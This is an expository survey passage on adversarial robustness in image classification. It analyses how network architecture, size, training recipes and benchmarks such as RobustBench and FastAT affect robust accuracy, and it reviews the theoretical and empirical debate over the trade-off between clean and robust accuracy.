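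These ranges are about twice as wide as the 7.5-point gap between Rebuffi and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 and their WideResNet-70-16. This comparison doesn't establish that architecture explains a third of robust accuracy, because the ranges for size and training both depend on which models they start and end with. Leaving out the PreActResNet-18 cuts the range for size by more than half. Starting the training series with TRADES instead of Mądry and colleagues' network cuts the rise without additional images from 14 points to 5.

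The 9-point step to TRADES also comes partly from details other than its loss. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet-34-12 with both methods. It reached 49.18% under AutoAttack with ordinary adversarial training and 51.83% with TRADES, a difference of 2.65 points. The first figure is 5 points above Mądry and colleagues' entry, although the method is the same and the network is only slightly wider.

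One such detail is when to stop training. Robust accuracy can fall late in training, so researchers often keep the best intermediate version of a network instead of the last, but the leaderboard has no column for such choices. For Huang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-12, the last version scored 46.06%, and choosing the best one instead added 3.12 points, more than switching to TRADES did.

### Depth and width by stage

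Until about 2020, researchers widely assumed that adversarial training simply needed larger networks. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) questioned this, and Huang and colleagues tested it systematically by varying a WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks of layers each. They gave each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks, trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 in the same way, and measured accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

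Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on how the blocks were divided among the stages. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, with about half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th.

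Narrowing the last stage worked slightly better than shortening it. Reducing its width from 10 to 4 left the network with 17 million weights and raised PGD accuracy from about 52% to 55%. Huang and colleagues then scaled this design up and down. It reached 55.35% with 68 million weights, 54.99% with 17 million and 54.07% with 4 million. The arrangement of the layers thus mattered more than their total size, although accuracy fell to 50.90% in the smallest version, which had 1 million weights.

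To explain the result, Huang and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. A robust network needs a low rate near each image. For a network of n fully connected layers with random, normally distributed weights, they derived an upper bound on the expected constant:

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

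Here hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers make each factor larger if σⱼ stays the same, and more layers mean more factors. A larger network may therefore react more strongly to small changes, although it also has more capacity to learn attacked images.

The bound only partly explains the experiments. It treats all layers alike, so it gives no reason to narrow the last stage in particular. Huang and colleagues measured trained networks and found that narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive but not the network as a whole. They suggest that the last stage has more influence because it is closest to the output, which is plausible but is a conjecture.

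They finally compared a scaled-up version of the design, WideResNet-34-R, with a WideResNet-34-12 of nearly the same size. These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | WideResNet-34-12 | WideResNet-34-R | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| MART, which gives misclassified images more weight | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
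| Carmon and colleagues' method with 500,000 additional images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |

The new design raised robust accuracy with every training method, but by no more than 1.63 points. Switching training methods changed the same network's robust accuracy by up to 11.8 points. The leaderboard also lists a second WideResNet-34-R from the paper, whose weights were averaged over the course of training. It scores 62.54%, so averaging added 0.98 points, more than the redesign did with the same additional images.

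The measured gain also depends on the attack. With ordinary adversarial training, the redesign gained 2.26 points under PGD but only 0.85 under AutoAttack. Researchers who search for architectures with PGD because it takes less compute may overestimate how much the architectures they find improve robustness.

### Design changes at equal size

Peng and colleagues looked for design rules that also hold on ImageNet. For every stage of a network except the last, they divided the number of channels by the number of blocks, and they used the average of these ratios to describe the network's shape. They trained randomly sampled networks and found that the most robust ones had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The standard ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, so a more robust network of the same size is narrower and deeper. Their version has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, again with very little in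 the last stage. The first three stages have 36, 72 and 140 channels, which gives a ratio of about 9:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{36}{5}+\frac{72}{8}+\frac{140}{13}\right)\approx 9.0$$

Peng and colleagues then changed three other parts of the network. They added channels to the stem (the first few layers) and delayed part of the image shrinking that it normally does immediately. They inserted squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which let a network strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. They also replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth SiLU. The table shows the cumulative effect on ImageNet under a 10-step PGD attack with ε = 4/255.

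| Network | Weights | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 30.59% | |
| With new depths and widths | 25.8 million | 33.87% | 3.28 |
| With the new stem | 25.9 million | 34.90% | 1.03 |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 million | 36.43% | 1.53 |
| With SiLU | 26.2 million | 39.65% | 3.22 |

Each figure comes from three training runs, and the standard deviations were no more than 0.31 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The number of weights hardly changed.

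But good components do not always combine well. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, found that merging three width settings that each worked on their own made the network less robust. Huang and colleagues combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings, and none of the 25 combinations beat the simple change to the width of the last stage.

A component's effect can also depend on a minor setting. "Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness" found that squeeze-and-excitation blocks reduce robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues traced this to the blocks' reduction ratio, which controls how strongly they compress channel information. On a WideResNet-22-10, a ratio of 4 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.75 points and a ratio of 64 lowered it by 0.94. The earlier paper also found that smooth activation functions helped only when certain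 normalization parameters were exempt from weight decay (a routine penalty on large weights), so an apparent effect of architecture may come from how the model was trained.

Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments vary network size, design and training together. In the next table, "revised" networks follow the new design rules, and all figures are AutoAttack accuracies.

| Network | Weights | Adversarial training, standard | Adversarial training, revised | With 1 million synthetic images, standard | With 1 million synthetic images, revised |
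|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 48.45% | 51.96% | 61.66% | 65.11% |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 67 million | 49.35% | 51.78% | 62.83% | 65.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50.19% | 52.13% | 65.02% | 66.33% |

Moving from ordinary adversarial training to the recipe with synthetic images raises robust accuracy by 13 to 15 points. The revised design adds 1.3 to 3.5 points, with smaller gains for larger networks. Going from the smallest standard network to the largest adds 1.7 points without synthetic images and 3.4 with them. With synthetic images, the revised WideResNet-28-10 matches a standard network seven times its size.

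For these twelve scores, training accounts for 95% of the variance, design for 3% and size for 1%, with the rest due to interactions. These proportions are specific to this set of models and would be very different for another. If the comparison covers only the WideResNet-28-10 and replaces the synthetic-image recipe with TRADES, the average gain is 1.74 points from the training method and 1.91 points from the revised design, so training and architecture matter about equally.

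The revised design added only 0.38 points when Peng and colleagues used a WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million synthetic images. This was enough to set the 2023 record, although the difference is within sampling error. Experiments with smaller networks and fewer images show a clear benefit from design, but someone looking only at the record table would think it contributes almost nothing.

### Transformers and ImageNet

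Architecture has a larger effect on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues trained three standard networks and a revised version of each with ordinary adversarial training, then tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The revised design raised robust accuracy from 34.96% to 44.14% for the ResNet-50, from 39.78% to 46.26% for the ResNet-101, and from 42.00% to 48.94% for the WideResNet-101-2. The revised ResNet-50 was more robust than the standard WideResNet-101-2, which has almost five times as many weights.

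Size also matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In "A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers", Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT transformers with 26, 46 and 104 million weights. The largest was 5.82 points more robust than the smallest on ImageNet (47.60% against 41.78%), but only 1.44 points more robust on CIFAR-10 (57.58% against 56.14%). ImageNet has far more training images than CIFAR-10 and a hundred times as many classes, so larger networks may have more to learn from it. The comparison is rough because the two tracks use different attack limits.

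On CIFAR-10, the revised WideResNet-34-12, trained with synthetic images, scored 8.13 points higher than the largest XCiT, with fewer weights. Peng and colleagues present this as a success for their design, but the XCiT models were trained without synthetic images. On ImageNet, where neither model used synthetic images, a revised WideResNet beat the largest XCiT by only 1.34 points with the same number of weights. Wu, Song and colleagues later trained vision transformers on large numbers of synthetic CIFAR-10 images and reported a score above the best WideResNet's. The low rank of transformers in the CIFAR-10 table therefore mostly reflects the training recipes teams had tried with them.

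Using one recipe for every architecture does not fully solve this problem, because a shared recipe favours the networks it was developed for. Peng and colleagues trained more than 20 networks on ImageNet with a fast, one-step form of adversarial training. Under PGD, the ResNet-50 reached 30.43% accuracy, the small transformer Swin-T 18.49%, and the similarly sized ConvNeXt-T only 10.51%. Yet a published ConvNeXt-T trained with a more suitable recipe reached 41.60% under AutoAttack, a stronger test at the same ε. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results to optimizers, learning rates and data augmentation, since transformers and related networks usually need different settings. If each architecture has its own recipe, however, the results reflect the skill and effort of whoever tuned the training as well as the quality of the architecture.

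### Every network in a small search space

Hand-picked networks may distort the apparent effect of architecture because researchers rarely publish the bad ones. Two studies avoided this by testing every network in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection for research on automated network design. Each network repeats a small cell with six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, such as a convolution or no link. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which produce 6,466 distinct networks.

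Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked 6,466 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy across the attacks ranged from 21% to 40%. They concluded that careful design can double a network's robustness. This result may say little about the models on the leaderboard, because the average includes attacks as small as ε = 0.1/255 and none of the networks had undergone adversarial training.

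Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*. They adversarially trained the same 6,466 networks with a single recipe, three times on each of three datasets. They then compared rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking by PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training correlated at only 0.38 with Jung and colleagues' ranking by PGD accuracy after ordinary training. So a network that resists attacks relatively well after ordinary training is not necessarily a good choice for adversarial training. Ordinary clean accuracy was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.97.

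Wu, Liu and colleagues found that networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack ranged from about 40% to 70%, but the best networks differed much less. The most robust network in the collection reached 48.2% under PGD at ε = 8/255, while a random search of only 150 networks found one with 47.1% on average. A poor architecture can lower accuracy by many points, but it is easy to find an architecture within about a point of the best. Since teams seldom submit poor networks, a leaderboard mostly compares architectures from the narrow upper part of the range.

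### The FastAT Benchmark

A fair test of training methods should hold the architecture fixed. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) did this for fast adversarial training, a family of methods that train networks against attacks that need little compute, usually a single step. These methods can cause "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks while its clean accuracy stays high.

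Pan and Yao rewrote 21 methods and variants, including PGD baselines, in one code base. On the CIFAR datasets, they used each method to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and without additional images. For each run they kept the version with the highest PGD accuracy on images held out from training, and reported the mean of three runs.

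The number of epochs is fixed, but training time on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1,824 to 7,027 seconds. Pan and Yao report the time beside the accuracy so that readers can weigh the two. A benchmark with a fixed time limit could rank the methods differently, since the faster ones could use the remaining time for more epochs or a larger network.

Pan and Yao do not compare their results with the figures in the original papers, but four of the methods also have CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench:

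| Method | RobustBench network | RobustBench score | FastAT score (ResNet-18) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 43.93% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 s |
| One step with a random start | PreActResNet-18 | 43.21% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s |
| "Free" training, which reuses gradients | WideResNet-34-10 | 41.47% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 s |
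| PGD with weight averaging | – | – | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | – | – | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | – | – | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |

The four methods rank differently on the leaderboard and in the benchmark. GradAlign is 0.11 points behind PGD on the leaderboard but 3.66 points ahead in the benchmark. Free training is last on the leaderboard but slightly ahead of PGD in the benchmark. It also scores almost 3 points higher in the benchmark than it did originally, despite using a much smaller network than the original WideResNet. The smaller network cannot explain that gain, so it probably comes from the benchmark's training settings.

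The random-start method's standard deviation of 5.33 points shows how much a single leaderboard entry can depend on the training run. ELLE was even less stable on CIFAR-10, with a mean of 32.46% and a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass ordinary PGD training with much less computation. This conclusion depends on which version of PGD they are compared with. Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD with weight averaging as a separate entry, 6.16 points above plain PGD. Plain PGD therefore appears to have been trained without the averaging that the single-step methods had. No single-step method beats the averaged version on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. LIET is 0.11 points ahead of it on Tiny-ImageNet, but that difference is within the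 variation between runs. Single-step methods do save time, as NuAT and LIET come within half a point of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 in roughly 40% of the training time.

The choice of attack also changes the winner. On CIFAR-10, LIET leads the averaged PGD baseline by 1.80 points under a 50-step PGD attack and trails it by 0.50 under AutoAttack. LIET and several other methods in the benchmark are Pan's own, so an independent repetition using the public code would be valuable.

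A ranking from one controlled setting may not hold in another. NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, where its robust accuracy was 14.41%. Changing the network can also change the ranking. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, TRADES was 3.34 points better than ordinary adversarial training on a WideResNet-28-10, but 0.06 points worse on a ResNet-50. The FastAT Benchmark also excludes additional images, so it cannot show which method would gain most from the synthetic datasets used to set the recent records.

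## How clean and robust accuracy move together across models

Clean and robust accuracy mostly rise together across the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table, because additional images and larger networks improve both. The rise in the robust accuracy record would mean less if models had given up clean accuracy to achieve it. Within a single training method, however, increasing robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this tradeoff is unavoidable.

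### The correlation across the table

In Carlini's saved 2024 copy of the table, 23 of the 94 entries have at least 90% clean accuracy. Of these, 17 have robust accuracy above 56%, and the other six are below 37%. RobustBench's April 2026 table adds four such entries, all with robust accuracy above 56%, for a total of 21 above 56% and six below 37%.

The six weak entries all date from 2019 or 2020. Only one listed model from those years, by Gowal and colleagues, combined 90% clean accuracy with high robust accuracy. All 20 entries from 2021 or later with at least 90% clean accuracy have robust accuracy above 56%. High clean accuracy has therefore changed from a sign of weak robustness to a sign of strong robustness.

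Pearson's correlation coefficient is 1 if all points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Calculated from the April 2026 table, with best known robust accuracy, it takes these values:

| Entries included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 0.27 |
| All except the five failed defences (below 10% robust accuracy) | 93 | 0.53 |
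| Only those above 37% robust accuracy | 87 | 0.77 |
| Dated 2018 to 2020 | 44 | 0.00 |
| Dated 2018 to 2020, without the certified five-layer network | 43 | −0.18 |
| Dated 2018 to 2020, only those above 37% | 33 | 0.68 |
| Dated 2021 or later | 54 | 0.73 |

A researcher could report a negative, zero or strongly positive correlation for the same three years by choosing which entries to count. Leaving out the five failed defences is reasonable because they have almost no robustness to compare. The 37% limit is harder to justify because it also removes models such as those from "Bilateral Adversarial Training" (92.80% clean, 29.35% robust) and "Adversarial Interpolation Training" (90.25% and 36.45%), which are evidence that some forms of adversarial training trade robustness for clean accuracy.

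Part of any positive correlation is built in, because a model must classify an image correctly before it can resist an attack on it. For this reason, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) argues for studying accuracy, robustness and robust accuracy separately. Among the 87 entries above 37%, models keep about 65% of their correct answers under attack on average. If that share were the same for every model, each extra point of clean accuracy would add about 0.65 points of robust accuracy. The fitted line instead rises 1.8 points for each point of clean accuracy, so models with higher clean accuracy also keep a larger share of their correct answers.

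The relation differs for models without adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted formula for the ℓ∞ norm, the change needed to fool a model shrinks by about half as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

### Data and network size raise both accuracies

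Comparisons within one paper show where much of the positive correlation comes from. All scores are from RobustBench.

| Paper | Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Additional real images for a WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, with real images | 89.48% → 91.10% | 62.76% → 65.87% |
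| Rebuffi and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, with 1 million synthetic images | 83.53% → 88.54% | 56.66% → 64.20% |
| "A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers" | XCiT-S12 to XCiT-L12 | 90.06% → 91.73% | 56.14% → 57.58% |

A team with more training images and a larger network tends to score higher on both clean and robust accuracy, so differences in resources between teams produce a positive correlation across papers. But a larger network does not always improve clean accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues moved from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 without additional images, robust accuracy rose by 0.32 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.35.

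### The robustness weight in TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES after splitting a model's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

R_nat is the share of unaltered images that the model misclassifies. R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. The boundary error therefore equals the clean–robust gap.

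The two terms of the TRADES loss correspond to these two parts, and the weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second one counts. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and changed nothing else. These are eight of the results, with robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
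|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The correlation over all ten settings is −0.92. The robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost also falls steeply as β rises. It is 6.4 points when β goes from 0.1 to 0.2, about 2 points from 1 to 2, and a third of a point from 4 to 5. That last gain is no larger than the variation between training runs.

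The TRADES entry on the leaderboard reflects the same choice between clean and robust accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered a WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. Ranking by robust accuracy favors the β = 6 model, which is the one in the table, although a user who rarely faces attacks might prefer the β = 1 model.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST's handwritten digits, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

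Adjusting training to favor clean accuracy does not always reduce robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model on several attack sizes and varies how often clean images appear in training. Doubling the weight on clean images raised the clean accuracy of both networks tested on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy fell by 1.64 points for the WideResNet-28-10 but rose by 1.40 points for the ResNet-18.

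### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

Such experiments cannot show whether a better method would avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no method can avoid it.

Each example in their task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

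An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 is too small to flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

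$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

The factor arises because the classifier must give the same label to attacked positive examples and unaltered negative ones when their features look the same. An attacked positive example has weak features that look negative and, in 95% of cases, a strong feature that looks positive. Unaltered negative examples show the same combination in the 5% of cases where their strong feature is misleading. Labeling this combination positive therefore gets 95% of the attacked positives right and 5% of the unaltered negatives wrong, a ratio of 19 to 1.

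More training data would not remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because the conflict comes from the data distribution. Photographs may or may not resemble this task. The conflict arises only when the data has features that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse, and it disappears if the strong feature is always right.

### Whether image classes are far enough apart

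Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes lie too far apart for the conflict to be inherent. For each training image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label, then repeated the search for test images. The table gives the smallest distances. The training figure for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, excludes three duplicate or very noisy images.

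| Dataset | Between training images | Between test and training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

If two images are more than 2ε apart, permitted changes to both cannot make them identical. For CIFAR-10, 2ε is 0.062, less than a third of the smallest distance.

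Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier always exists when the classes are separated. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attack that moves the image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays correct.

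This classifier needs to know every possible image of each class, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets. Large distances between those images therefore don't rule out an inherent trade-off. If someone drew 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with the numbers above, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the attacker's limit. The sample would look far better separated than CIFAR-10, even though that task provably has a trade-off.

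Yang and colleagues' training experiments are stronger evidence. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network thus achieved high clean and robust accuracy together on its training images, and most of the loss of accuracy appeared on new images.

They next added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. With β = 6, TRADES gained 3.74 points of robust accuracy and 0.23 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the gains were 5.12 and 1.63 points. The trade-off remained for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.44.

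### The role of finite training data

If the problem lies in generalization, more data should reduce it. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a linear classification problem in which ℓ∞ robustness requires more training examples than clean accuracy does. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues explained in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) how attacked training images can harm clean accuracy even when all their labels are correct.

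Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights, which predicts a number instead of a class. The true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), and among all weights that fit it, the training procedure picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong by 1, and the other two are right. Adding a second input, (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 each. The error in the first weight falls to 0.5, but the second weight is now also wrong by 0.5.

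The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies. If the second input has nine times the variance of the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5. The error rises even though the extra example is correct, because the model has too little data to determine all the weights. With enough data to determine them, the extra example no longer increases the error.

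Raghunathan and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew, which suggested to them that the trade-off might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with very small training sets, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with larger ones. These findings can both be true if adversarial training begins to reduce clean accuracy as the training set grows, then reduces it less as the set grows further.

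Raghunathan and colleagues also studied robust self-training, the approach behind Carmon and colleagues' 2019 record. An ordinary model labels additional images, which are then used to train the robust model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off in their linear setting. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set. Gowal and colleagues' network gained 5.81 points of clean accuracy from additional images, which fits this explanation well.

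They argue less convincingly that a robust and accurate classifier must exist because people are one, since the permitted changes are meant to be imperceptible. Bartoldson and colleagues later found 727 attacked CIFAR-10 images that people could no longer reliably recognise, so people are not a perfect example of such a classifier at ε = 8/255.

### Redefining robustness

Pang and colleagues argued in "Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition" (2022) that the usual definition of robustness creates part of its conflict with accuracy. That definition requires a model to give the same answer for every permitted version of an image, even where the true label probabilities change. They proposed instead comparing the model's prediction for an altered image with the true label probabilities for that altered image.

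An example from Zhang and colleagues' TRADES paper shows the difference. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has 100% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every input positive scores 50% on both measures, so it is more robust by the usual definition. Under Pang and colleagues' definition, the first classifier is perfect because it still labels the input correctly at its new position.

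The new definition doesn't help when an attack leaves the true label unchanged, and the leaderboard still uses the old definition, under which the benefit is small. With 1 million synthetic images and a WideResNet-28-10, Pang and colleagues' model has 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues' model. With a WideResNet-70-16, Pang and colleagues' model is 0.47 points better on clean images and 0.85 points worse under attack.

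### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory supports both sides, depending on the assumptions. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They built on Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so accuracy is lost because the set of models is too limited. They proved that the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth.

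The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but the number of additional errors depends on how many images lie between its old and new positions. The constants also depend on the data, so a large loss of accuracy at ε = 8/255 remains possible. For finite training sets, the proof requires at least about (1/ε)^{1.5d} examples in d dimensions. Applied literally to CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, this requirement exceeds 10^{6,900} images at the same ε.

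*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simple type of transformer on normally distributed classes. It finds that, except in a special case, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy a fixed amount below the best possible level, even with unlimited data. More data alone therefore does not always remove the trade-off, although this result may not apply to photographs, which are not normally distributed.

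Experimental papers increasingly treat the trade-off as a problem to fix. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it inherent to adversarial training but tries to raise both clean and robust accuracy, citing theoretical work that questions whether the trade-off is necessary. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) claims such a gain in its title. A method that improves both accuracies over a baseline shows that the baseline's accuracies were lower than they had to be. The improved method may still trade one accuracy for the other, as TRADES does whenever the trainer changes β.

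The evidence for CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the clean accuracy that early robust models lost was due to limited data and imperfect training, since later models have recovered part of it. It is still unknown whether the loss can be eliminated at ε = 8/255, because no listed model has done so and no proof rules it out.

### The clean–robust gap of the record holders

The gap between clean and robust accuracy has shrunk by more than half since 2018. The last column shows the share of each model's correct answers that stay correct under attack.

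| Date | Record holder | Clean–robust gap (points) | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 43.1 | 50.5% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 31.8 | 62.5% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 30.2 | 66.4% |
| Oct 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 25.2 | 72.3% |
| Mar 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 25.7 | 72.2% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 22.2 | 76.2% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 20.0 | 78.7% |

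From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points and clean accuracy by 6.5, which narrowed the gap between them. Because both rose, the gains in robustness did not come from sacrificing clean accuracy overall. The only clear sacrifice was in TRADES, which had 2.2 points less clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' model. Carmon and colleagues more than recovered that loss within the year.

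A model with a wider gap can still be the better one. Rebuffi and colleagues' model improved on its predecessor in both accuracies, but its gap is 0.4 points wider because clean accuracy rose more. The smallest gap in the table, 12.1 points, belongs to the certified five-layer network, with 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy. It keeps 73% of its correct answers under attack, a slightly larger share than the record holders of 2020 and 2021, but its gap is small because it classifies so few unaltered images correctly in the first place. A classifier that always answered "ship" would have no gap, with 10% accuracy on both measures. The certified network also lowers the mean clean accuracy that Bunzel reports for the 2020 models to 84.56%, from 86.2% without it.

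### Ensembles with 95% clean accuracy

The two listed models with the highest clean accuracy each combine a robust network with an accurate but fragile one. Adaptive Smoothing has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, and MixedNUTS has 95.19% and 69.71%. Both pair a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. Adaptive Smoothing adds a third network to control the mixing, while MixedNUTS combines the outputs with a nonlinear formula and needs no further training.

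A plain weighted average is enough to show why mixing works. Let g be the accurate network's probability for a class, h the robust network's probability, and α the weight on the robust network:

$$(1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha\,h$$

Suppose α is 0.75. On an unaltered image, the robust network might give 35% to the correct class and 45% to a wrong one, while the accurate network gives 99% to the correct class. The weighted average is about 51% for the correct class and at most 35% for the wrong one, so the ensemble corrects the robust network's mistake.

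Under attack, the accurate network may assign 100% probability to a wrong class. The ensemble then stays correct only if the robust network gives the correct class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than that wrong class, or 33 percentage points in this example. If the robust network gives the correct class 70% and the wrong class 20%, the ensemble gives them 52.5% and 40% and is still correct. If the robust network gives them 50% and 30%, the ensemble gives them 37.5% and 47.5% and is wrong, although the robust network alone would have been right. The ensemble therefore loses robustness on images that the robust network classifies correctly by too small a margin.

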